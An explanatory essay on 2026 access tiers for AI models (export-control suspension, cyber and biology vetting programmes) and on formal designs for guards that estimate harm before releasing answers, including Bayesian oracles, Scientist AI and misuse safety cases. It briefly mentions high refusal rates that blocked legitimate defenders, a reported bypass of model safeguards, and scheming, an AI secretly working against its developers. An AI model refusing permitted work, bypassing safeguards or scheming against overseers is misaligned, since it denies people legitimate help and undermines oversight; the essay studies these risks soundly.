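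American export law contains an older rule based on the recipient. If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. An engineer may therefore need a government licence before she explains a design to a foreign colleague. Citizenship is easy to prove, but it is weak evidence of what a particular colleague intends to do.

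In June 2026 the government applied a broader restriction of this kind to two AI models from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos was available only to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic had developed the Fable models to offer similar capabilities to the public, with safeguards that block or limit those capabilities in risky areas. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff, from both models.

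A rule about recipients becomes a ban for everyone if the system can't detect the attribute it depends on. The order arrived at 5.21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company switched off both models for all its customers. ICTbusiness' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* explains that to comply in any other way, Anthropic would have had to verify every user's nationality. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* reported that the company had no way to apply the rule at the time.

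The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names a 2018 export control act as the order's most likely basis. Officials had often used this law to send private letters about chip sales to particular buyers, but never so broadly. They ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

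### Tiers of access in 2026

Later in 2026, developers expanded another kind of recipient rule, under which vetted users get fewer refusals. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many people who defend computer systems faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

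On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Liu describes them in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* as identical except that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, for vetted users. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra the same month and restricted its advanced cyber functions to selected testers.

On 6 October, Anthropic's programme for security work went from one level of access to three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them in detail, and the table compares them with OpenAI's two. Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

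| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Analysing malware, reviewing code | Organisations and individuals |
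| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments | Organisations |

Anthropic requires stronger evidence at each higher tier. Individuals who want Defense Access must prove their identity and describe their work. A company's own testing team that wants Red Team Access must show that the company has a security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide certificates, published work or a test report as evidence of skill. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government.

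OpenAI says it considers identity, risk, intended use and an applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. What its approval allows also depends on the model, and the same approval can allow less as models become more capable. By late November 2026, Daybreak Blue users got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but only the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. To get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, an organisation needed Daybreak Red and had to switch it on for each request. GPT-6 Cyber required a separate approval in addition to Daybreak Red.

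The rules for biology have changed in a similar way. At one point Anthropic told biologists and chemists to use its Opus-class models, because Fable would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on one benchmark of scientific work and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards. The small average gap understates the effect on biologists whose work falls entirely within the blocked area.

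In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Approval doesn't remove every rule about outputs. In its special access programme for life scientists, OpenAI allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks anything associated with weaponisation. Anthropic similarly prohibits some activities in every cyber tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

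### What a verifier can confirm

The rule that a developer enforces in such a programme is roughly

G(delivered(o, a) ∧ restricted(o) ⇒ approved(a))

where o is an output and a is an account. Given a reliable label "restricted", a verifier could prove that the software obeys this rule, much as an engineer can prove that a phone line plays only approved recordings. An auditor could also confirm that each approved account belongs to a registered company, that its certificates were genuine, and that somebody reviewed them before access began.

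In practice, rules about recipients apply to accounts, so a burglar who steals a locksmith's password receives whatever the locksmith would. Developers therefore regulate how people log in. Anthropic's Defense Access initially required a second proof of identity at login and new access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it also requires a login method that resists phishing, and it no longer accepts long-lived keys. Anthropic's console can check some of these settings, and keeps a workspace inactive until they are correct. For other requirements, such as background checks on staff in the higher tiers, Anthropic relies on the organisation's statement that it has met them. A verifier can confirm that someone signed the form, but that is weaker evidence than the background check itself.

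A recipient's intentions are even harder to verify. Anthropic forbids "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier, but a burglar who keeps his plans to himself does not trigger the rule. Background checks and a clean record lower the probability that a user is dishonest, but they are evidence of his past conduct and cannot establish what he intends to do now.

Offering two versions of Claude also assumes that Fable's safeguards hold, because vetting people for Mythos achieves little if anyone can defeat those safeguards and get the same answers from Fable. Anthropic understood that a report of such a bypass had prompted the June order, and replied that the reported method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It said no tester had found a method that worked broadly against Fable's safeguards, but that probably no developer can currently achieve perfect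 resistance. This admission is more persuasive than the reassurances because Anthropic was defending its own product.

A developer's log can't show whether a user passes an answer on to others. Barth and colleagues' logic can express the rule that a doctor never repeats what a patient told him, because the state in that logic records what everyone knows. But a hospital's log can't show what the doctor says outside work. A chatbot's log likewise ends when the answer arrives, and the user can copy the answer as often as he likes.

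Developers can control who uses the model more easily than where its answers go. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users from extending their access to customers or other outsiders. Anthropic lets an approved firm do security work for clients if the firm gets separate approval, its staff review the finished work, and clients never see the model's raw output. But a client can still forward a report that lists its own weak points. OpenAI's terms for biology require organisations to report suspected misuse within 24 hours, which helps only if they notice it.

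Limiting the number of users makes these failures rarer. Suppose each approved user has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking something serious or losing control of the account. The chance of at least one failure in a year is about 2.5% with 25 users, 7% with 75, and over 99% with 5,000.

### People without an institution

Whether tiers widen or narrow access depends on what the developer would do otherwise. A tier for vetted users lets some honest people in if she would have refused everyone, but turns most people away if she would have answered everyone. Anthropic has said that safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber skills must also be precise, because the same skills serve attack and defence, and that to its knowledge no developer had yet built such safeguards. If that is right, the realistic alternative to tiers for the most dangerous capabilities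 is refusing everyone, so tiers are an improvement. OpenAI's argument that defenders should have such tools before attackers use their own at scale also supports tiered access.

These rules mainly disadvantage people who could be trusted but have no organisation behind them. Independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, which cover much ordinary defensive work, but not for the penetration testing tiers, though OpenAI notes that a few individuals may have Red access as exceptions. A small testing firm without one of the industry credentials on Anthropic's list needs a business registration at least a year old, so experienced testers who founded a firm last month have to wait. OpenAI's biology tier requires an organisation, which excludes an able biologist who is between jobs.

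Individuals need not be less honest than the employees of a large company. They are at a disadvantage partly because nobody else answers for them. An employee has colleagues who may notice misuse, and the company can accept financial liability. OpenAI's biology terms, for instance, require most customers to cover losses that others suffer when someone breaks the terms. Individuals can sign the same promise, but it offers less protection if they have little money. This is a fair reason for caution at the highest tiers, but a poor one for refusing help they could easily get from another model, because the refusal then delays them and protects hardly anyone.

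Developers could narrow the gap by accepting more evidence that doesn't depend on an employer. A researcher's record of responsibly reported flaws is public and hard to fake. Someone who wants to test a website could prove that she controls it by placing a file on it that only its operator could add. Both companies already restrict security work to systems that users own or have permission to test, and this check would let them rely less on the user's word. It suits flaws found on only one website, but it is less useful for flaws that many systems share. The owner of the jammed safe can show that it is hers, but the explanation that lets her open it would also let someone open her neighbour's safe of the same model.

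## Predicting the consequences of a disclosure with a world model

Even after checking who is asking, a developer still has to guess what each person will do with the answer. A more direct approach is to predict the consequences of each answer and withhold it if serious harm is too likely. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of designs based on this idea, called Guaranteed Safe AI.

A system of this kind combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, so the verifier checks an output's modelled effects as well as its text. The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. If the specification concerns harm, those effects include what a recipient does with an answer, whom the recipient tells, and what those people do in turn.

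Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide if it worked. World models run from level 0, which means having none, to level 5. At level 1 the developer uses a trained simulator that nobody can look inside. At level 2 a machine learns a range of causal models, and people check whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed. At level 3 human experts audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The rule that a phone line plays only its approved recordings comes close to level 5, since it concerns nothing outside the line.

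Specifications are placed on a scale from level 0 to level 7. A policy in ordinary English that a language model interprets, like the ones OpenAI uses for safe-completions, would be at level 2. A hand-written rule about a limited property, such as who can log in, is at level 3. A level 7 specification would encode everything that people might want in every context.

A developer can use different levels of rigour to model different parts of one system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the highest level for a machine's sensors and a lower one for its dealings with people, because social phenomena can't be modelled as rigorously. This division is sensible for a robot, but for a system that only answers questions, nearly all the uncertainty about harm lies in its dealings with people.

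### A threshold on predicted harm

Let H be the event that serious harm follows, and let x be everything the system knows about the request and the person making it. A developer could release an output o only if

P(H | o, x) − P(H | no answer, x) < L

where L is the most extra risk she will accept. Without the subtraction, a robbery that was likely anyway would make the system withhold even the shop's opening time.

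This rule needs no list of hazards. It would catch the last digit of the safe's code, the owner's bus number and the loose back panel, as long as the world model predicted what a burglar would do with each. All the difficulty is now in estimating the two probabilities, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a robust rule against "harmful" advice needs a very detailed world model.

Even a perfectly clear policy can be impossible to enforce without mistakes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, if a language model can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Suppose the policy forbids any computer program that would eventually open the safe. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it would do this, for the same reason that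 none can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. A filter that blocks all the forbidden programs must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

The theorem no longer applies if a developer narrows the policy enough. If she forbids only programs that would open the safe within an hour, a computer can check each program by running it on a simulated lock for an hour. The theorem also doesn't show how often a real filter makes mistakes. A more ordinary obstacle to a rule about predicted harm is that somebody has to supply the probabilities.

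### Two ways to model the people who read an answer

One way to model people without understanding them is to allow for anything they might do, which Dalrymple and colleagues call nondeterminism. The world model lists the possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. This keeps the model open to inspection, and it works well for the lift, where an engineer can prove that the doors stay shut between floors whichever buttons people press.

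Worst-case analysis works badly for disclosures. If people may do anything, one possible caller robs the shop on hearing "we open at nine" and goes home if he hears nothing. For him, the opening time raises the chance of a robbery from 0 to 1, and the same is true of almost every other useful answer. The developer could instead compare the worst possible caller who gets an answer with the worst possible caller who doesn't, but then almost every answer passes, including the code itself. A person might dial 317 without having heard anything, so the worst case is a robbery even if the phone line gives no answer.

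To get a sensible verdict, she has to restrict the set of behaviours. She might assume that a caller can choose the right code only by luck or by using what he knows, but then she needs to specify what he might know. Alternatively, she can assign probabilities to what people know and do. The table shows how the predicted effect of "the last digit is 7" depends on these choices when the lock allows one guess and every burglar tries it.

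| Assumption about callers | Largest increase in the chance of a robbery per call |
|---|---|
| They may do anything at all | 1 |
| Any of them may be a burglar who knows the first two digits | 0.9 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 is a burglar, but any burglar may know the first two digits | 0.0009 |
| 1 in 10,000 is a burglar, and no burglar knows any digit | 0.0000009 |

A verifier could prove every figure in the table, given the assumption beside it. The smallest is one millionth of 0.9, although the sentence and the safe are the same. That figure depends entirely on two estimates about the callers. If ten times as many of them are burglars, the risk is ten times as high, and if those burglars also know the first two digits, the risk rises by another factor of a hundred.

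The limit of 1 in 1,000 is a compromise between the two approaches. The developer doesn't have to know how many burglars call, only that their share is no higher than the limit, and she assumes nothing about what they know. She still needs evidence that the limit holds for the people who ask about the code.

### Dickson's critique and Ammann's reply

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon have world models good enough for strong guarantees. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out design errors in its landing software, but this did not guarantee a successful landing, which a short circuit could still have prevented. Dickson expects guarantees about AI in the physical world to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods.

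His objection is strongest where people are involved. Suppose a developer wants to know whether someone could use a chatbot's answer to spread disinformation. The answer might end up on social media, in a political speech or in an email to anyone, so she can't tell which people to model. Checking that the answer is true doesn't help either, because true information, such as a genuine photograph, can mislead people who see it out of context.

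Dickson also argues that modellers lack the starting data they would need. Scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. One of them thought a map of an entire brain was unlikely in the next few decades. This argument seems weaker to me, because we can predict that a burglar will use a code to open a safe without mapping his brain.

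*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple's co-author Ammann, makes a similar point in general terms. Ammann distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that gives a temperature only as "less than 50" can be accurate without being exact, and that may be all a safety proof needs. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, she recommends "sound overapproximations", which err on the side of including too much. For uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, she suggests using ranges, as in the limit of 1 in 1,000 burglars.

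She adds that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a formal world model at least makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues go further, arguing that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That argument may hold for a system that acts on its own plans, but it doesn't apply to information hazards, because the recipient does the planning. For example, a printed list of codes for opening safes is dangerous even though it contains no world model.

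Ammann concedes much of what Dickson claims about modelling people. She thinks the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes their behaviour predictable in aggregate. She also doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. A commenter on her post asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which is roughly what a rule about disclosures needs.

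The law of large numbers helps with predicting common harms. An insurer can predict how many houses in a city will be burgled next year without knowing who the burglars will be. The law helps much less with rare disasters, because a single person can determine whether one happens.

### A budget for serious events

Suppose a society will tolerate an average of 0.01 serious events a year from a chatbot, or one per century, and the chatbot gives 100 billion responses a year. The average response may then add a risk of at most

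0.01 / 100,000,000,000 = 1 / 10,000,000,000,000

which is 1 in 10 trillion. The figures are only illustrative, but any service with many users and a low tolerance for disasters will arrive at a very small number.

A developer can't confirm a number like that from experience alone. If each response independently has a probability p of causing a serious event, the chance of no event in n responses is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. A developer who has seen no events in n responses can therefore say with 95% confidence only that p is below 3/n. After a year without an event, she has shown that the expected number is below three a year, which is 300 times the budget. To confirm that the risk is within the budget, she would need 30 trillion responses without an event, which would take 300 years.

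Those 300 years would also have to resemble one another. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They warn that this record may no longer predict how the car will perform if other motorists learn to drive more aggressively around such cars. Burglars can similarly learn what to ask a chatbot. Counting the events is also difficult, because harm may come years after the answer, and a burglar has no reason to tell anyone where he got the code.

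A more practical method is to divide the risk into parts that someone can measure. The table does this with invented figures.

| Part of the risk | Estimate | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Response concerns a dangerous subject | 1 in 1,000,000 | The system's logs |
| Filter lets through a harmful answer on such a subject | 1 in 1,000 | Tests |
| Recipient means to do harm | 1 in 100 | Surveys and crime records |
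| Answer makes the difference between failure and success | 1 in 100 | Trials with volunteers |

Multiplying the four estimates gives 1 in 10 trillion, and each is large enough to study. But each has to apply to the cases that passed the one before. People who mean to do harm will try harder than others to get past the filter. If it fails for them 1 time in 10, the true risk is 100 times the budget, even though the filter's average failure rate may still be close to 1 in 1,000. The evidence for the last two estimates is also much weaker than for the first two, because criminals don't fill in surveys reliably and the volunteers in trials aren't criminals.

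Errors in the world model use up the budget too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proof about the model should hold in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If each response counts as a step, ε must be about 1 in 10 trillion for the proof to have a 99% chance of holding for all 100 billion responses. This is as small as the risk bound the developer wanted to prove.

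Safety cases already divide risk in a similar way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) limits the probability of harm without human malice to 1 in 20,000 in its example of a company, RobotCorp. It allots half of this limit to mistakes and half to scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. It leaves the argument about mistakes to a separate safety case and has not yet set the allocations for the next division. Dividing the limit is easy, but each part then needs evidence. Information hazards also mostly belong with malicious harms, which this part of the argument excludes.

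### A bound from plausible theories

Nobody knows which world model is correct, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider many at once and call each one a theory. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the member who is right may be outvoted. If it instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate can't be lower than the true probability.

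A large enough committee would include somebody who thinks everything is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues therefore drop theories that the evidence has made implausible. Each theory τ starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates it when data D arrive:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

Suppose the developer of the phone line has three theories about its callers.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Added chance of a robbery from the last digit |
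|---|---|---|
| Callers are honest | 0.90 | 0 |
| Callers are burglars who know nothing | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Callers are burglars who know the first two digits | 0.01 | 0.9 |

Averaging over the theories gives an added risk of about 0.0098, so with a limit of 0.05 the line would give out the digit. Bengio and colleagues' more cautious method ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk given by any theory it keeps. If α is 0.05, the method discards the theory about informed burglars, the bound is 0.009 and the line still gives out the digit. If α is 0.005, the method keeps that theory, the bound rises to 0.9 and the line withholds the digit.

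If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never below the true probability of harm. This result doesn't require independent observations, which matters because callers may react to what the line told earlier callers. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result that uses only the theory with the highest product of probability and harm. It holds once there is enough data, but doesn't specify how much.

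Both results assume that the list of theories includes the true one, with a prior probability above zero. If no theory includes a burglar who knows that the owner took her code from her bus, data about other burglars will not add one that does. The developer also has to choose α without knowing which theory is true. With a million equally probable theories and a δ of 5%, α must be below 1 in 20 million. A theory then stays in the set until the evidence against it is overwhelming, and a single theory that predicts serious harm is enough to block an answer. A 5% chance that the bound fails is also large for anyone who will tolerate only one serious event per century.

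Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if it pays out more than a certain amount. The player doesn't know how much each arm tends to pay. A guard blocks any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is too high, and a game lasts at most 25 turns. With α close to 0, the guard blocked almost everything, so the player rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few arms and the player often died. The guard also usually underestimated the danger of arms with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion.

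Another guard, used for comparison, had the true theory, but the player still died often when it allowed a 10% risk per turn, because 25 turns at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion. A loose limit on the risk of each action is therefore unsafe even with an accurate model. A chatbot that gives billions of answers has the same problem on a much larger scale.

The method also depends on a reliable record of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories of what a signal means: that harm has occurred, or that someone has recorded harm. The data can't separate the two as long as the records are correct, and if recording ever fails, the data will favour the wrong one. A small α will probably keep both theories in the set, so the system can try to avoid a first failure. For disclosures, however, the record is probably incomplete from the start. The police may record a burglary without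 learning that the burglar had telephoned the shop.

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including how to limit excessive caution and how to correct for errors in the estimates when the AI system proposing an action may have learned to exploit them. They also want a way to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something whose probability a system can estimate.

### Scientist AI

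In later work, Bengio tries to build a system that could supply such estimates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a powerful system designed to have no goals of its own. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), it would give probabilities instead of definite answers. It would also run alongside an AI agent, estimate how likely the agent's actions are to cause harm, and block those that seem too risky.

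LawZero, the non-profit developing the system, announced a mathematical safety case in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The underlying paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), leaves people to decide what counts as harmful, because that is a question of values. They can describe the harmful event in ordinary language, and the system assigns probabilities to several interpretations of the description, which lets it make conservative decisions. This responds to the problem of turning language into probabilities, though the interpretations still have to include what people meant.

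The system's own predictions can be hazardous, so a guard applies a rule much like the threshold on predicted harm. It withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, compared with giving none. A fixed rise in log-odds multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p) for a probability p, by a fixed factor. For example, raising the chance of a robbery from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 10, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies them by 9. A limit set between those factors would block the prediction that adds 0.009 to the risk and allow the one that adds 0.4. A lower limit would block both, but also many answers that multiply a negligible risk.

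A guard also needs probabilities that fit together. The predictor in this design can estimate the chance of a robbery directly, or consider each kind of caller and take a weighted average:

P(robbery) = Σ P(kind of caller) × P(robbery | kind of caller)

If the limit is 0.005, a direct estimate of 0.001 allows the answer, while an average of 0.0098 blocks it. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that Scientist AI's training penalises such inconsistencies, and examines whether current language models avoid them without that training. It cites earlier work showing that language models' probabilities break even simpler rules, such as that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 1. A predictor can also be perfectly consistent but inaccurate, for example if it is certain that no caller is a burglar.

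In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Bengio discussed extending the design to turn the predictor into a capable agent, which he believes would preserve the design's safety guarantees. Wiblin also reports two criticisms, that the approach would be less technically solid in practice and that it may arrive too late to matter. For information hazards, an honest predictor with little data on what people do with answers should give very uncertain predictions, so a cautious guard would have to withhold a great deal.

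### A safety case for a population of users

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, estimate the harm done by a whole population of users instead of predicting the effects of each answer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs is for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm, and whose safeguards try to prevent this. The risk in a year is

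R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for one with the protected assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

In this model, safeguards work by delaying users. The developer pays a "red team" to try to get forbidden answers, and records how long it takes. A user of the protected assistant eventually has the same chance of success as a user of an unprotected one, but it takes longer to get there, and many people give up first.

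Suppose 100 people a year try to break into safes with the help of an assistant. Eighty of them give up after 30 days, and 20 continue for 90. Safeguards triple the time it takes to make the same progress, so someone who uses an assistant with safeguards for 90 days gets as far as they would in 30 days without them.

| Assistant | Success by day 30 | Success by day 90 | Expected robberies a year |
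|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Unprotected | 8% | 25% | 11.4 |
| Protected | 2% | 8% | 3.2 |

The unprotected assistant adds 9.6 robberies a year and the protected one adds 1.4. If each costs £10,000, the protected assistant's uplift is £14,000 a year, and the developer compares that figure with her limit.

The red team measures the delay directly, and tests of the model's capabilities help to estimate success with an unprotected assistant. The number of attempts, the damage and how long people keep trying are the weakest inputs, because they come from surveys of experts. The estimated uplift is proportional to the number of attempts, so a tenfold error in one is a tenfold error in the other. Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. That is fair if the developer uses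 it to find out which estimates matter most, but the final figure is not a guarantee.

They also list the model's assumptions and say that some are false, though a developer can make them conservative. One is that nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' effort. Another is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. This leaves out a person who would never have considered a robbery until the assistant mentioned the photograph of the code. A third is that attempts are independent, which is false if one person finds a way past the safeguards and shares it.

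Clymer and colleagues plan for that last case. In their plan, the developer keeps testing after release, and improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month if the predicted risk approaches the limit. In one simulation with example figures, all the safeguards suddenly fail, but the risk takes three months to cross the limit because people need time to complete an attempt, so a month's delay in responding is acceptable.

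The argument works best when causing harm takes weeks and many requests. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to justify when a few requests are enough, and getting a safe's code takes only one. A burglar with the code can reach the safe within an hour, long before the next review of the evidence. The method is therefore better suited to long projects that an assistant helps with step by step than to single dangerous facts.

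### When the model contains the hazard

A world model that can recognise a dangerous statement may itself be dangerous to publish. For the phone line's model to predict that "the last digit is 7" will lead to robberies and "the last digit is 4" won't, it has to contain the code. Anyone who can consult the model can find the code by testing ten statements for each digit, 30 in all. A model that covered more subjects would be more useful to a criminal, because he could use it to find which of many statements do the most to help someone cause harm.

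Dalrymple and colleagues count public scrutiny of assumptions among the main benefits of formal guarantees, but a world model that predicts the consequences of disclosures can't be fully open to such scrutiny. A developer can safely publish her limit on risk and her method of calculation, but not the details of the model, which determine whether the system blocks the right answers.

Governments have the same problem with classification guides, which tell officials what to keep secret. A guide has to describe the secrets precisely enough for officials to recognise them, and some guides are classified. In the Progressive case, the Department of Energy classified a letter that only identified published sources. Companies that screen DNA orders face a similar problem. They can compare orders with a public list of regulated organisms, but if their biologists discover that an unlisted sequence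 is dangerous, adding it to a public database would reveal the discovery. If they restrict access to that part of the database, outside scientists can't check it for mistakes.

A less precise model can be safer to publish. If the phone line's model treats every statement about a digit as dangerous, true or false, it doesn't need to contain the code, but it also blocks more harmless answers. To block "the owner takes the 317" while allowing "the 42 goes to the station", a model has to record that the code is the owner's bus number. A public model without that information would have to block every bus number or none.

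A list of permitted outputs also reveals little about which outputs are dangerous. Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, writes in a comment on Ammann's post that he assumes DNA machines would use a "whitelist" of safe sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board. Readers of the list could see which sequences the board had approved, but not whether an unlisted sequence was dangerous or just hadn't been assessed. A whitelist suits a machine with a limited set of legitimate uses, but not a general chatbot.

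Ammann suggests that developers could verify some safety properties in zero knowledge, which would let outsiders check a claim without seeing sensitive data. A developer could commit to a secret, encrypted list of hazards that she couldn't later alter without detection, then prove that each released answer had passed a check against it. The public would know that the check had taken place, but not whether the list was complete or included facts that were merely embarrassing to her company. Someone would have to read the list to find out, so the public would still depend on a few auditors with permission to see it.
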